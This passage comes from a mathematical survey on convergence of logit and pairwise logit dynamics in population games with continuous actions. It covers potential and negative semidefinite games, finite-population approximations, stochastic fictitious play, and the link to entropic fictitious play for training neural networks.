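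A full proof of convergence still needs a compact set that the path does not leave. Assume that payoffs are Lipschitz in the action x with constant C, and that the initial density is positive with a bounded slope. Let R be the largest payoff gap in any state, and let α = 1/(1 + exp(R/η)). Every acceptance probability lies between α and 1 − α, and so do the inflow and the exit rate at every action. If p(x) exceeds (1 − α)/α = exp(R/η), the outflow from x exceeds the inflow and p(x) falls. Similarly, p(x) rises if it is below exp(−R/η). The density therefore stays between two positive constants, the larger of which we call P.

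The bound on the slope of the density comes from comparing two actions x and y. The inflows and the exit rates at x and y each differ by at most C|x − y|/(4η), because the acceptance probability changes by at most 1/(4η) per unit of payoff difference. Any gap between p(x) and p(y) closes at a rate of at least α, while the differences in inflow and exit rate widen it by at most C(1 + P)|x − y|/(4η) per unit of time. The slope therefore never exceeds the larger of its initial value and C(1 + P)/(4ηα).

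These bounds define a compact set, and the rest of the argument is the same as for the logit dynamic. The pairwise logit dynamic therefore converges to the set of logit equilibria in every potential game with Lipschitz payoffs, at least from such initial densities. If the initial distribution is less regular, part of it remains at time t, and one would have to treat that part separately, as above, though it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt).

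### Small noisy steps uphill

In the two dynamics so far, a player can jump to any point of the interval. Simon Anderson, Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, instead let players adjust their actions gradually towards higher payoffs, with normally distributed errors. In a short time dt, a player at x moves by

U′(x, μ) dt plus a random step with mean 0 and variance 2η dt,

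where U′ is the slope of the payoff in the player's own action. Players who reach 0 or 1 turn back. This rule requires less knowledge than the others, because a player only has to know whether a slightly higher or lower action would pay more, and by how much. It needs a payoff with a slope, however, so it does not apply to markets with undercutting.

The density satisfies the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how drift and random steps change a distribution. In terms of the virtual payoff, it is

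∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x (p ∂v/∂x).

Players drift towards higher payoffs, and the random steps spread them out, which has the same effect as the deduction −η log p. Multiplying by v and integrating by parts gives

dΦ/dt = ∫ p(x) (∂v/∂x)² dx.

The rate is never negative and is zero only if v is constant. As before, the rest points are the logit equilibria, and Φ is a Lyapunov function. Anderson, Goeree and Holt concluded that their process is stable in all potential games.

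The three processes can converge at very different speeds. Suppose that payoffs do not depend on the state and that two equally good actions lie on either side of a valley in which the payoff is lower by 0.5. Under the logit dynamic, the relative entropy D(p‖ℓ) falls at least as fast as e^(−t), whatever the shape of the payoff. Under pairwise updating, it falls at least as fast as e^(−t/(2 max ℓ)). A player who takes small steps has to accept lower payoffs to cross the valley, which takes a time of order exp(0.5/η), or about 22,000 units at η = 0.05. The population quickly settles around each peak, but the shares at the two peaks may take a very long time to reach their equilibrium values.

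### Several equilibria

A rising Φ does not determine which equilibrium the population reaches. Suppose people choose how much to use a messaging service. Each unit of use is worth m, the mean use in the population, and costs 0.45. A person who uses x units gets a payoff of x(m − 0.45), and the potential is m²/2 − 0.45m. At η = 0.05, there are three logit equilibria.

| Mean use in equilibrium | Φ | Starting means that lead there |
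|---|---|---|
| 0.182 | −0.101 | Below 0.366 |
| 0.366 | Lower than at some nearby states | Exactly the equilibrium mean |
| 0.885 | −0.065 | Above 0.366 |

A population that starts with a mean of 0.3 ends at low use, although Φ is higher at the other stable equilibrium. To reach that equilibrium, the population would have to pass through states with lower Φ than the low-use equilibrium, which the dynamic does not allow. Convergence can also be slow when the mean starts near the middle equilibrium. If it starts 0.0001 above, it takes about 14 units of time to rise by 0.1.

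Lahkar and colleagues state that the limit points are local maximisers of Φ, but this is false for some initial states. In the original coordination game, with a threshold of 1/2 and η = 0.05, any population that starts with a mean of 1/2 keeps that mean and converges to the uniform density. The uniform density is not a local maximiser, because some nearby states with a mean slightly above or below 1/2 have higher Φ. The proof does show that the limit points are logit equilibria and form a connected set.

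If the equilibria are isolated, a connected set of them is a single point, so the population settles down. Otherwise, the general theorem leaves open whether it stops or keeps drifting among equilibria with equal Φ. Consider players who choose a time of day, with 0 and 1 both standing for midnight, and who like to act when others do:

U(x, μ) = ∫ cos(2π(x − y)) μ(dy).

The payoff in each pair is symmetric, so this is a potential game. For η below 1/2, there is a logit equilibrium centred on each time of day, and Φ is the same at all of them. The proof shows only that the population approaches this ring of equilibria or the uniform density. In this example, however, the logit choice has the same centre as the current state, so the centre never moves and players end up meeting at the time they favoured at the start.

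### Concave potentials and neural networks

If F is concave, there is only one logit equilibrium, and the approach to it has a simple rate. Let p* be the equilibrium density and Φ* the maximum of Φ. Concavity means that F lies below its tangent at the current state, so

Φ* − Φ(μ) ≤ [∫ U(x, μ)p*(x) dx + ηH(p*)] − [∫ U(x, μ)p(x) dx + ηH(p)].

The brackets contain the logit player's objective, evaluated at p* and at p. The objective's maximum is η log Z, and its value at p is η log Z − ηD(p‖ℓ). The gap Φ* − Φ is therefore at most ηD(p‖ℓ). Since Φ rises at a rate of at least ηD(p‖ℓ), the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

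This rate depends neither on the noise level nor on the details of the game. Concavity also implies that ηD(p‖p*) is at most the gap. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance to equilibrium is then at most

√(2(Φ* − Φ(μ(0)))/η) e^(−t/2).

For the untaxed fishers who start with efforts between 0.75 and 0.85, this bound is 0.013 at time 10. Low noise makes the constant larger but does not change the exponent.

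The same equation is also used in machine learning, where, as Yoshioka and Tanaka note, it is called best response dynamics or entropic fictitious play. *Entropic Fictitious Play for Mean Field Optimization Problem* (Chen, Ren and Wang, 2022) proposes using it to train two-layer neural networks. Each neuron corresponds to a player, and its parameters correspond to an action. The network's output is an average over neurons, so when there are very many of them it depends only on the distribution of their parameters. The training loss is convex in this distribution, though not in the parameters of the individual neurons, so minus the loss is a concave potential.

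Chen and colleagues' algorithm has two loops. The inner loop holds the current distribution fixed and samples new parameters from the corresponding logit density. The outer loop replaces a small share of the current distribution with these samples. They prove exponential convergence at a rate that depends only on the speed of the outer loop, consistent with the e^(−t) bound above. They also test the method on a small example.

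A common alternative is gradient descent with added noise, which is the small-step rule applied to neurons. Its known exponential rates depend on a constant that is determined by the shape of the loss and can be very small when good regions are far apart. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly with theirs, because their theorem assumes exact samples from the logit density, and drawing such samples can be slow when the density has several separate peaks. The same difficulty is implicit in the economic model's assumption that a revising player can survey all actions at once.

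Particle dual averaging, an older method, has the same two-loop structure but averages past payoffs instead of past distributions. The two methods coincide when payoffs are linear in the state. Chen and colleagues attribute particle dual averaging's lack of an exponential convergence rate to its ever smaller steps. *Primal and Dual Analysis of Entropic Fictitious Play for Finite-sum Problems* (2023) compares both methods with noisy gradient descent on a two-layer network and notes that all three can solve the same fixed-point equation, in which the parameter distribution equals the logit choice it induces.

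The e^(−t) bound no longer holds without concavity. In the messaging game, for example, the dynamics move slowly at first when they start near the middle equilibrium. *Non-convex entropic mean-field optimization via Best Response flow* (Lascu and Majka, 2025) studies the non-concave case. On a bounded action interval, the earlier contraction argument still gives an exponential rate when the noise is strong.

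## Convergence where crowding lowers payoffs

A potential exists only if players affect one another symmetrically, and many forms of crowding are one-sided. Suppose a ticket office opens at time 1 and serves people in order of arrival. Each person chooses an arrival time x in [0,1]. Early arrivals wait longer for the doors to open, and late arrivals have more people ahead of them in the line. Let the payoff be

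U(x, μ) = 2x − μ([0, x)) − ½ μ({x}),

where the last term reflects a random order among people who arrive together. Someone who arrives at 0.3 lowers the payoff of someone who arrives at 0.6, but not the reverse, and the game has no potential. The logit dynamic nevertheless converges in this game, and the guaranteed exponential rate is the same at every noise level.

### Negative semidefinite games

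A game is negative semidefinite if

∫ (U(x, μ) − U(x, ν)) (μ − ν)(dx) ≤ 0

for all population states μ and ν. It is negative definite if the inequality is strict whenever μ and ν differ. The difference μ − ν is positive on the actions that gain players in a shift from ν to μ and negative on those that lose them, so the shift does not, on average, favour the actions players move to.

If players meet in random pairs, the integral depends only on the sums f(x, y) + f(y, x). In a symmetric zero-sum game these sums are all zero, so the integral is zero. The integral is also zero for the ticket line, because the payoffs from being ahead of someone and being behind them always add up to the same total. A potential game is negative semidefinite exactly when its potential is concave.

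Road traffic games may or may not satisfy the condition. Suppose each driver delays only later drivers, lowering their payoffs by c·exp(−d/h), where d is the gap between departures. If a small share ε of drivers moves to a departure time that is d earlier or later, the payoff at the new time falls by cε(1 − exp(−d/h)) relative to the payoff at the old one. This game is negative definite. Lahkar and Riedel report that a 2011 dissertation by Hu studied a class of departure-time games that satisfy the strict inequality for states with a density. Hu concluded that the logit equilibrium is asymptotically stable but did not settle which notion of distance the claim refers to.

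A bottleneck with a fixed capacity behaves differently, because each additional driver adds the same delay for everyone who joins the queue afterwards. Suppose a share ε of drivers moves from a departure time that gets them to work early to one that gets them there late. The average delay falls by the same amount at both times, because an average driver at the early time goes from having half of the movers ahead to having none, and an average driver at the late time goes from having all of them ahead to having half. A minute saved is worth more to a driver who is already late than to one who would spend it waiting at work. The late departure therefore becomes more attractive compared with the early one, so the game is not negative semidefinite. *Stable Day-to-Day Dynamics for Departure Time Choice* (2020) describes all earlier day-to-day dynamics for a single bottleneck as unstable. This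 is compatible with Hu's result, which concerns a different model of congestion.

Perkins and Leslie state that their contest over a resource is negative definite, but it is only semidefinite. The integral equals

−(C/2)(m − m′)²,

where C is the cost of injury and m and m′ are the mean levels of aggression in the two states. It is zero for any two states with the same mean. The contest's infinitely many Nash equilibria also rule out negative definiteness. If μ and ν are both Nash equilibria, then ∫ U(x, μ)(μ − ν)(dx) ≥ 0 and ∫ U(x, ν)(ν − μ)(dx) ≥ 0. Adding the two contradicts the strict inequality unless μ = ν. The mistake does not affect convergence, because the proofs below need only the weak inequality.

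### Only one logit equilibrium

A negative semidefinite game has at most one logit equilibrium, even if it has many Nash equilibria. Suppose μ and ν are logit equilibria with densities p and q. Then U(x, μ) equals η log p(x) plus a constant, and U(x, ν) equals η log q(x) plus another constant. The constants drop out of the integral in the definition, which becomes

η ∫ (log p(x) − log q(x)) (p(x) − q(x)) dx = η (D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)).

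The right side is positive unless p = q, but the definition requires it to be at most zero, so the two equilibria are the same. Lahkar and Riedel prove uniqueness by differentiating the virtual payoff along the line between two states, which requires smoother payoffs than this argument does.

In the ticket line, the logit equilibrium has an explicit density:

p*(x) = 2 / (1 + exp((1 − 2x)/η)).

In the Nash equilibrium, arrivals are spread evenly over [½, 1] and everybody earns 1. The logit density smooths the jump at ½ into an S-shaped curve. At η = 0.1, about 7 per cent of people arrive before ½.

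### A function that falls at rate 1

Without a potential, Φ is not available as a Lyapunov function. Lahkar and Riedel instead adapt a function that Hofbauer and Sandholm had used for finitely many actions. It can be written as

G(μ) = η D(p‖ℓ(μ)).

A logit player maximises average payoff plus η times entropy. G is how much a player would gain on this objective by using the logit choice instead of drawing an action at random from the current population. It is zero only at a logit equilibrium.

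To find how G changes over time, write it as

G(μ) = η log Z − ∫ U(x, μ) p(x) dx − ηH(p),

and let U̇(x) be the rate at which the payoff of action x changes as the population moves. The first term changes at the rate ∫ U̇(x)ℓ(x) dx. Differentiating the other two terms and using dp/dt = ℓ − p gives

dG/dt = ∫ U̇(x) (dp/dt)(x) dx − η (D(ℓ‖p) + D(p‖ℓ)).

The second part is the rate at which Φ rises in a potential game. The first part measures whether payoffs rise where players are arriving. To find its sign, apply the definition of a negative semidefinite game to the states at times t and t + h, divide by h², and let h go to zero. The first part is therefore at most zero. (The appendix of Lahkar and Riedel prints "nonnegative" here, but their argument needs "nonpositive".) Dropping it, together with the term in D(ℓ‖p), leaves

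dG/dt ≤ −G,

so G shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t).

G also bounds the distance to the equilibrium μ*. Since p* is one of the densities the logit player could choose,

G(μ) ≥ ∫ U(x, μ)(p*(x) − p(x)) dx + ηH(p*) − ηH(p).

By the definition of a negative semidefinite game, replacing U(x, μ) with U(x, μ*) does not increase the right side. After the replacement, the right side is the difference between the values of p* and p for a logit player who faces μ*. That difference is ηD(p‖p*), so G(μ) ≥ ηD(p‖p*). Combining the two results gives

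D(p(t)‖p*) ≤ e^(−t) D(p(0)‖ℓ(μ(0))).

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance to equilibrium is at most

√(2D(p(0)‖ℓ(μ(0)))) e^(−t/2).

The initial relative entropy is at most R/η − H(p(0)), where R is the largest payoff gap, so the result covers every initial state with finite entropy.

If arrivals in the ticket line are uniform at first and η = 0.1, the initial relative entropy is 2.70 and the bound on the distance is 0.016 at time 10. With η = 0.01, the bound takes about 2.8 more units of time to reach the same value. If the initial density is bounded, convergence eventually speeds up. As the ratio p/ℓ approaches 1 at every action, D(ℓ‖p) and D(p‖ℓ) become nearly equal and G falls at a rate close to 2, so the total variation distance shrinks at a rate close to 1.

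The proof assumes that payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz in total variation. This makes them differentiable in time at almost every moment along a solution, which is enough for the calculation. Payoffs may still jump from one action to the next, as they do in the ticket line when many people arrive together. The decay of G also proves that an equilibrium exists. The population moves at speed ‖L(μ) − μ‖, which is at most √(2G/η), so the decay of G makes the total length of its path finite. The path therefore converges in total variation, and its limit must be a rest point.

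In their 2014 paper, Lahkar and Riedel used only the fact that G does not rise, and proved that a population that starts close to the equilibrium in total variation stays close to it in the weak sense. They did not prove convergence until the journal version.

### Starting from a point mass

If everybody starts at the same action, G is infinite at all times. Perkins and Leslie therefore consider a second solution, which starts at some time τ₁ from σ, the distribution of players who have revised, also used for potential games. This solution comes close to equilibrium within a further time τ₂ that does not depend on where the population began. If τ₁ is large enough, the original population stays near this solution, because σ is then close to μ and the gap between the two solutions grows by at most a fixed factor over time τ₂.

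Convergence is therefore uniform, meaning that for any required accuracy, there is a single time by which the population has reached it from every initial state. Perkins and Leslie write out the proof for two-player zero-sum games and sketch it for negative definite population games. Lahkar and Riedel note that the method extends to semidefinite games.

The published theorem gives no rate, but following σ over time supplies one. Since σ follows the logit dynamic up to an error of order e^(−t), repeating the calculation for G gives, after time 1,

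dG(σ)/dt ≤ −G(σ) + c e^(−t)

for some constant c. Hence G(σ) is at most a constant times (1 + t)e^(−t). Even from a point mass, then, the guaranteed rate is the same as before, apart from a factor that grows slowly with time.

### Two-player zero-sum games

The same function works in two-player zero-sum games where each player follows the logit dynamic against the other's current mixed strategy. Let G be the sum of the two players' relative entropies, each multiplied by η. The players' payoffs sum to zero, so the two terms containing U̇ cancel. From this, Perkins and Leslie derive dG/dt ≤ −G and prove that play converges in total variation from every pair of initial strategies. The proof requires payoffs to be bounded and Lipschitz in the actions. Perkins and Leslie also use the theorem to study learning from sampled play.

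Convergence need not be direct. In the continuous version of matching pennies, let a and b be the deviations of the two players' mean actions from ½. Near equilibrium, they satisfy

da/dt = b/(12η) − a,  db/dt = −a/(12η) − b.

The means spiral inwards. At η = 0.005, each circuit takes about 0.38 units of time and shrinks the deviations by about 31 per cent. With less noise the players circle faster, but the deviations still shrink at rate 1.

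In *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow*, Lascu, Majka and Szpruch extend the theory to payoffs that are nonlinear in the mixed strategies, if they are convex in the minimising player's strategy and concave in the maximising player's. The action sets may be unbounded, because the penalty is relative entropy with respect to a fixed reference distribution. The payoff's first and second derivatives with respect to the strategies must be bounded, but the payoff need not be smooth in the actions. If the relative entropies of the strategies with respect to the current logit choices are finite at the start, they fall at least as fast as e^(−αt), where α is the speed at which players adjust. This rate does not depend on the noise level. For the Fisher–Rao flow, which resembles the replicator dynamic with an entropy term, the known rate worsens exponentially as noise goes to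 zero.

They also show that the total amount the two players could gain by deviating, counting their entropy penalties, lies between η times the relative entropies to equilibrium and η times the relative entropies to the logit choices. If payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, this total equals the upper bound, G. Fictitious play follows the same path with time replaced by its logarithm, so with α = 1, G falls only like 1/t.

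Convergence is also slower in discrete steps. Lascu, Majka and Szpruch cite a later algorithm that needs on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) steps to reach an error of ε, whereas the continuous dynamic needs a time of order log(1/ε). If the payoff is not convex–concave, *Non-convex entropic mean-field optimization via Best Response flow* shows that enough noise still makes the joint logit response a contraction. That result uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, and it allows the two players to differ in noise level and speed.

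### Dissipativity and its conditions

Anderson and colleagues look for conditions on the revision rule that do not involve the particular game. They treat the rule as a system that turns payoffs into movements of the population, while the game turns the population's state back into payoffs. For negative semidefinite games, the main condition is a version of what engineers call passivity. It requires a function Σ of the population state and current payoffs that is never negative, is zero only when the population is at rest, and satisfies

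dΣ/dt ≤ ∫ U̇(x) (dμ/dt)(dx)

for every path of payoffs, whether or not a game generates it. In a negative semidefinite game the right side is at most zero, so Σ cannot rise.

Their theorem also requires Nash stationarity, meaning that the population is at rest exactly when no player can gain by switching. If payoffs are also weakly continuous and smooth in the state, a population that starts near the set of Nash equilibria stays near it in the weak sense. Under a strict form of passivity and some further continuity, the population converges weakly to this set from every initial state. The theorem covers Cheung's impartial pairwise rules and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, in which players move to actions that earn more than the population average.

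Neither logit dynamic meets these conditions. Under both, players leave some Nash equilibria, so Nash stationarity fails. The pairwise logit dynamic is also not in the theorem's class of pairwise rules, because its players sometimes accept worse actions. For the logit dynamic, G satisfies the passivity inequality, as the calculation above shows, but it contains entropy and so lacks the weak continuity that the theorem requires. Convergence of the logit dynamic therefore depends on the separate proof in total variation.

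The continuity conditions matter even for rules that are Nash stationary, as the war of attrition shows. Let T be the longest time a player can hold out and V the value of the prize. Ties split the prize, and both rivals pay for the time until the first one gives up. The integral that defines negative semidefiniteness is

−∫ (μ([t, T]) − ν([t, T]))² dt,

so the game is negative definite. With T = 2 and V = 1, the Nash equilibrium puts 22 per cent of players at exactly T. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic cannot create a point mass there, and in simulations by Anderson and colleagues it fails to converge to the equilibrium. If they replace the jump in payoffs at ties with a continuous function, their theorem applies and the dynamic converges. When players respond to a smoothed record of past payoffs instead of current ones, even this continuous game oscillates persistently in simulation.

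The logit dynamic converges in the original war of attrition at every noise level, because payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz in total variation. As noise vanishes, however, its equilibrium does not approach the Nash equilibrium. If F(x) is the share of players who give up by time x, the equilibrium density satisfies

η p′/p = Vp − (1 − F).

Solving for p as a function of F gives

p = (1 − F)/V − η/V² + k exp(VF/η),

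where the condition that F reaches 1 at time T determines k. As η goes to zero, F(x) tends to 1 − exp(−x/V) for every x below T, and the remaining share exp(−T/V) gathers just below T. In the example this share is 13.5 per cent, not 22 per cent. In the limiting state, holding out until exactly T earns 0.07 more than any other action. Logit players do not exploit this advantage because they choose any single action with probability zero.

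### The pairwise logit dynamic

The pairwise logit dynamic of Yoshioka and Tsujimura has the same unique rest point, but the argument using G does not prove convergence to it. In the derivative of G, the change in payoffs is multiplied by ℓ − p. Under pairwise updating, ℓ − p is no longer the population's direction of motion, so the definition of a negative semidefinite game does not determine the sign of this product. Convergence can be proved with a different function, which compares actions two at a time. The proof below is derived from the equation of Yoshioka and Tsujimura, not from a published theorem.

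For any two actions x and y, consider how the players at these actions divide between them. The actual share at x is p(x)/(p(x) + p(y)), and the share under logit choice is ℓ(x)/(ℓ(x) + ℓ(y)). Let d(x, y) be the relative entropy of the actual division with respect to the logit division, and define

Γ(μ) = (η/2) ∬ (p(x) + p(y)) d(x, y) dx dy.

Γ is never negative and is zero only at the logit equilibrium. As before, its derivative has two parts. The part due to changing payoffs is ∫ U̇(x)(dp/dt)(x) dx, which is at most zero in a negative semidefinite game. It remains to show that the other part, due to players' movements at fixed payoffs, is negative.

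This part is −η times an integral over triples of actions. Number the actions in a triple so that the ratios g = p/ℓ satisfy g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ g₃. Write gᵢⱼ for (pᵢ + pⱼ)/(ℓᵢ + ℓⱼ), and let

Jᵢⱼ = ℓᵢℓⱼ(gᵢ − gⱼ)/(ℓᵢ + ℓⱼ)

be the net flow from i to j. Up to a positive factor, the triple contributes

J₁₂ log(A/B) + J₂₃ log(B/C) + J₁₃ log(A/C),

with A = g₁g₂₃, B = g₂g₁₃ and C = g₃g₁₂. The flows are nonnegative and A ≥ C, so a term can be negative only if B > A or B < C. To compare the terms, let

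X = ℓ₁g₁(g₂ − g₃), Y = ℓ₂g₂(g₁ − g₃), W = ℓ₃g₃(g₁ − g₂).

Multiplying out gives, with the same positive factor k each time,

J₁₃(A − C) = k(g₁ − g₃)(X + Y + W),

J₁₂(B − A) = k(g₁ − g₂)(X − Y − W),

J₂₃(C − B) = k(g₂ − g₃)(W − X − Y).

If B > A, then log(B/A) ≤ (B − A)/A and log(A/C) ≥ (A − C)/A. The first line is larger than the second, so the positive term J₁₃ log(A/C) outweighs the negative one. If B < C, then log(C/B) ≤ (C − B)/B, so we compare the first line divided by A with the third divided by B. The former is larger because (g₁ − g₃)/g₁ ≥ (g₂ − g₃)/g₂ and because (g₂₃ − g₃)W ≤ g₃Y, which gives g₁₃(X + Y + W) ≥ g₂₃(W − X − Y). Each triple therefore contributes a positive amount unless its three ratios are equal, and Γ decreases strictly until p = ℓ.

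The proof for potential games constructs a compact set without using the potential, so the same set completes the argument here. If payoffs are Lipschitz in the action and the state, and the initial density is positive with a bounded slope, the pairwise logit dynamic converges in total variation to the unique logit equilibrium of any negative semidefinite game. Near equilibrium, the distance to it shrinks at a rate of at least about 1/(2 max p*).

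This rate can be much lower than 1 when noise is small and the equilibrium is concentrated, and no general bound on it can be independent of η. With U(x) = x, a player at the best action leaves it at a rate of about 0.69η, so a population that starts too tightly bunched near that action takes a time of order 1/η to spread out.

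## Finite populations and games with complementarity

The convergence results so far apply to populations with infinitely many members. Real populations are finite and their members revise at random moments, so the population's path is random. The logit dynamic describes only the average movement of the population.

According to *Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of a textbook on agent-based models, the approximation works over a finite time, for a large population, and only if few players revise at once. In the contest over a resource with η = 0.005, for example, if everybody revised at once, a mean of 0.8 would drop to about 0.005 and then alternate between 0.99 and 0.003 forever instead of settling near 0.259. If a fixed share of the players revises in each round, the equilibrium is stable only when that share is below about 9 per cent.

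### From a grid to the continuum

With a continuum of actions, both the number of players and the number of actions have to grow. *A Deterministic Approximation Approach to the Continuum Logit Dynamic* (Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy, 2022) lets both grow for players who meet in random pairs. An action x then earns the average of f(x, y) over opponents' actions y, so payoffs are linear in the population state. The journal version, *The logit dynamic in supermodular games with a continuum of strategies* (2023), also covers only pairwise interaction.

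They divide [0,1] into N = 2ⁿ cells of equal width and replace f(x, y) with its value at the left ends of the cells that contain x and y. All actions in a cell then have the same payoff, which depends only on the share of players in each cell. Let δ be the largest difference between f and this step function. Changing every payoff by at most δ changes the logit choice by at most δ/η in total variation, by the same calculation that gave the Lipschitz constant K/η. If the original and the step-wise logit dynamic start from the same state, the distance between them at time t is therefore at most

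(δ/η) (e^((K/η − 1)t) − 1) / (K/η − 1).

Lahkar and colleagues prove a cruder bound of the same kind. For any fixed t, their bound goes to zero as δ does, and δ goes to zero as the cells shrink if f is continuous. If f changes by at most C per unit of either argument, δ is at most 2C/N. A payoff that jumps when a seller undercuts a rival needs a separate proof.

The random process runs on the left end points of the cells. If there are P players, one of them, chosen at random, draws a new action from the N points with logit probabilities every 1/P units of time. These probabilities equal the shares that the step-wise logit density assigns to the cells, so the finite game and the step-wise game agree exactly on average movements. A population on a grid is still at total variation distance 2 from any density. Lahkar and colleagues therefore spread the players at each grid point evenly over the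 cell to its right. They prove that, for large enough P, the probability that this smoothed population strays from the step-wise dynamic by ε or more before time T is at most

2N exp(−P C ε²),

where C now depends on T and the payoffs but not on the initial state. Combining the two steps shows that the smoothed population stays close to the continuum logit dynamic up to time T with a probability that goes to 1, if P goes to infinity first and N afterwards. (The theorem as printed starts the deterministic path from the unsmoothed population, which is at distance 2 from the smoothed one at time 0. It is correct if both start from the smoothed state.)

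The number of players P has to go to infinity before the number of cells N does, because of sampling error. Suppose all actions earn the same, so that after a while the players' actions are independent uniform draws. The total variation distance between the smoothed population and the uniform density is about √(2N/(πP)) on average. For 10,000 players it is 0.09 with 128 cells and 0.26 with 1,024. If N goes to infinity while P stays fixed, the fraction of cells that the players occupy goes to 0 and the distance goes to 2.

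The theorem is little help in judging how many players are enough. With payoffs no larger than 1, η = 1 and T = 1, the constants in the proof make C smaller than 10⁻¹⁹⁰, so the bound is informative only for more than 10¹⁹⁰ players. The sampling errors above suggest that far smaller populations follow the equation well, at least when players do not react strongly to one another.

### A long time or a large population

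The time horizon T also has to stay fixed while the population grows. In the messaging game with η = 0.05, an infinite population that starts with a mean use of 0.3 settles at 0.182 and stays there. A finite population eventually leaves, because at some point enough people will happen to choose high use at about the same time.

In a potential game, one can estimate how long this takes. The random process is reversible, and in the long run it visits each state with frequency roughly proportional to exp(PΦ/η), where Φ is the entropy-adjusted potential. To leave the low-use equilibrium, the population must pass the middle equilibrium, where Φ is lower by 0.0025, so the expected wait grows like exp(0.05P). This factor is about 140 for 100 people and about 4 × 10²¹ for 1,000. Returning from high use takes much longer, since Φ must fall by 0.038 and the wait grows like exp(0.77P).

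If time goes to infinity first, the population spends almost all of its time near high use, wherever it started. If the number of people goes to infinity first, a population that starts at 0.3 remains at low use. *On Perturbed Best Response Learning and Equilibrium Selection* (Mukherjee, 2025) has a chapter on how random evolution selects among equilibria in potential games with a continuum of actions. Lahkar and colleagues point out that moving between equilibria can take too long to matter for any social or economic process, which they think is why economists have mostly preferred the deterministic equations. In the messaging game, the deterministic prediction is clearly the relevant one for a population of 1,000, but it may not be for a population of 100.

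### Cells for the pairwise dynamic

Yoshioka and Tsujimura also use cells for the pairwise logit dynamic. Let x_i be the midpoint of cell i and s_i the share of players in it. Their discretised equation is

ds_i/dt = (1/N) Σ_j a(x_j, x_i, s) s_j − (s_i/N) Σ_j a(x_i, x_j, s),

where a is the probability of accepting a candidate, as before. The factor 1/N is the probability that a uniform candidate falls in a given cell. They allow payoffs of the form

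U(x, μ) = g(∫ f(x, y) μ(dy)),

with f continuous and g Lipschitz, so payoffs need not be linear in the state.

Their convergence proposition says that, at a fixed time t, the solutions of the discretised and the original equation converge to each other in total variation as N grows if their initial states do. When both start from the same state, the distance between the solutions at time t is at most a factor D(t) times the largest difference between f and its step approximation. Every action lies within 1/(2N) of the midpoint of its cell, so if f changes by at most L per unit of either argument, that difference is at most L/N and the distance is of order 1/N.

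No scheme based on step functions could improve this order in total variation. For example, when U(x) = x and η = 0.25, the true rest density is proportional to exp(4x). The discretised rest point gives exactly the right share of players in every cell, because the flows between cells cancel when shares are proportional to exp(4x_i). But the step density is constant within each cell while the true density varies, which leaves a distance of about 1/N, or 0.01 with 100 cells. An economist who only wants cell shares or averages can therefore expect smaller errors than the proposition guarantees.

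For a fixed number of cells, the discretised equation also describes the average movement of a finite population that uses the pairwise rule on N actions. By the standard theorem for finite action sets, a large population follows the discretised equation over a fixed time. This result and the proposition on cells together justify the continuous pairwise equation, as for the logit dynamic, with P again going to infinity before N.

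### Stochastic fictitious play

The logit dynamic also arises when a few players learn by playing the same game again and again. In the stochastic fictitious play of Perkins and Leslie, each player believes that an opponent will act as in the past, and draws an action from the logit response to that belief. If σₙ is the belief about one player after n rounds and x is that player's next action, the new belief is

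σₙ₊₁ = σₙ + (1/(n + c)) (δₓ − σₙ),

where δₓ is the point mass at x and c > 0 is a constant that determines how much weight the initial belief has. Write L for the logit response from which the player draws x. The change in belief is then

(1/(n + c)) [(L − σₙ) + (δₓ − L)].

The first bracketed term is the right-hand side of the logit dynamic, and the second is a random error with mean zero. The steps get smaller, so beliefs follow the dynamic more and more slowly. After n rounds, about log n units of the dynamic's time have passed.

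Proving that beliefs follow the logit dynamic in the long run requires showing that the random errors cancel. With finitely many actions, a routine variance argument shows this. With a continuum of actions, the argument fails in total variation, because a point mass and a density are always at distance 2 and point masses at different actions cannot offset one another. Over a series of rounds whose steps add up to T, the accumulated error therefore has norm 2T, however late the series begins.

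The errors cancel in the weak distance. For any continuous function g, the difference between g(x) and its expected value has mean zero, and the variance of the accumulated error is at most a constant times the sum of the squared steps. That sum is finite, so the error over late rounds goes to zero. This is harder to prove for all the relevant functions g at once. To do so, Perkins and Leslie replace each point mass with a narrow spike, apply a known result for square-integrable functions, and show that the replacement changes little. Xiaohong Chen and Halbert White had earlier avoided point masses by updating beliefs towards a smooth distribution centred symmetrically on the observed action, but Perkins and Leslie note that no such distribution exists when the action is at the end of the interval.

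Their theorem shows that in two-player zero-sum games with bounded, Lipschitz payoffs, beliefs converge weakly to the set of logit equilibria with probability 1. The proof relies on the zero-sum logit dynamic converging uniformly over initial states. Beliefs cannot converge in total variation, because if they start as point masses, they remain collections of point masses. The densities from which the players draw their actions do converge in total variation, since the logit map turns weak convergence into strong convergence.

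Perkins and Leslie simulate continuous matching pennies, with (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) as the first player's payoff, η = 0.005 and c = 20. Initially, the first player believes the second always chooses 1, and the second believes the first always chooses 0. The first player responds with the density proportional to exp(100x), whose mean is 0.99, far from the 0 that the second player expects. After about 20 rounds, the mean of the second player's belief reaches 1/2, and the second player switches from high to low actions. Beliefs continue to cycle as they approach the uniform density.

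A circuit near equilibrium takes 0.38 units of the dynamic's time, so the number of rounds, including the 20 from the initial belief, must grow by about 46 per cent during each circuit. Each circuit therefore takes more rounds than the last. Near equilibrium, random play also leaves an error of about 0.29/√n in the mean of each belief. The players respond strongly to errors much larger than η, and the typical error takes about 3,300 rounds to fall to 0.005.

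The simulation is easy. The payoffs are linear in a player's own action, so the logit density is exponential and a formula turns a uniform random number into a draw from it. If payoffs were quadratic, the density would be a normal density truncated at 0 and 1.

Perkins and Leslie apply the same method to a single population. In each round, the whole population observes one action drawn from the current logit density, and a small share of its members adopt it. If the sum of these shares is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, the population converges weakly to logit equilibrium in negative definite games. The method needs a set of states that attracts all solutions uniformly. In games with several stable equilibria, early random actions can determine which one the population reaches.

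### When higher actions reinforce each other

Several equilibria are common when players want to do more of what others do more of. To define such games, one needs to say when a whole population takes higher actions than another. Write μ ≼ ν if, for every x, the share of players above x is at least as large in ν as in μ. A game is supermodular if μ ≼ ν implies

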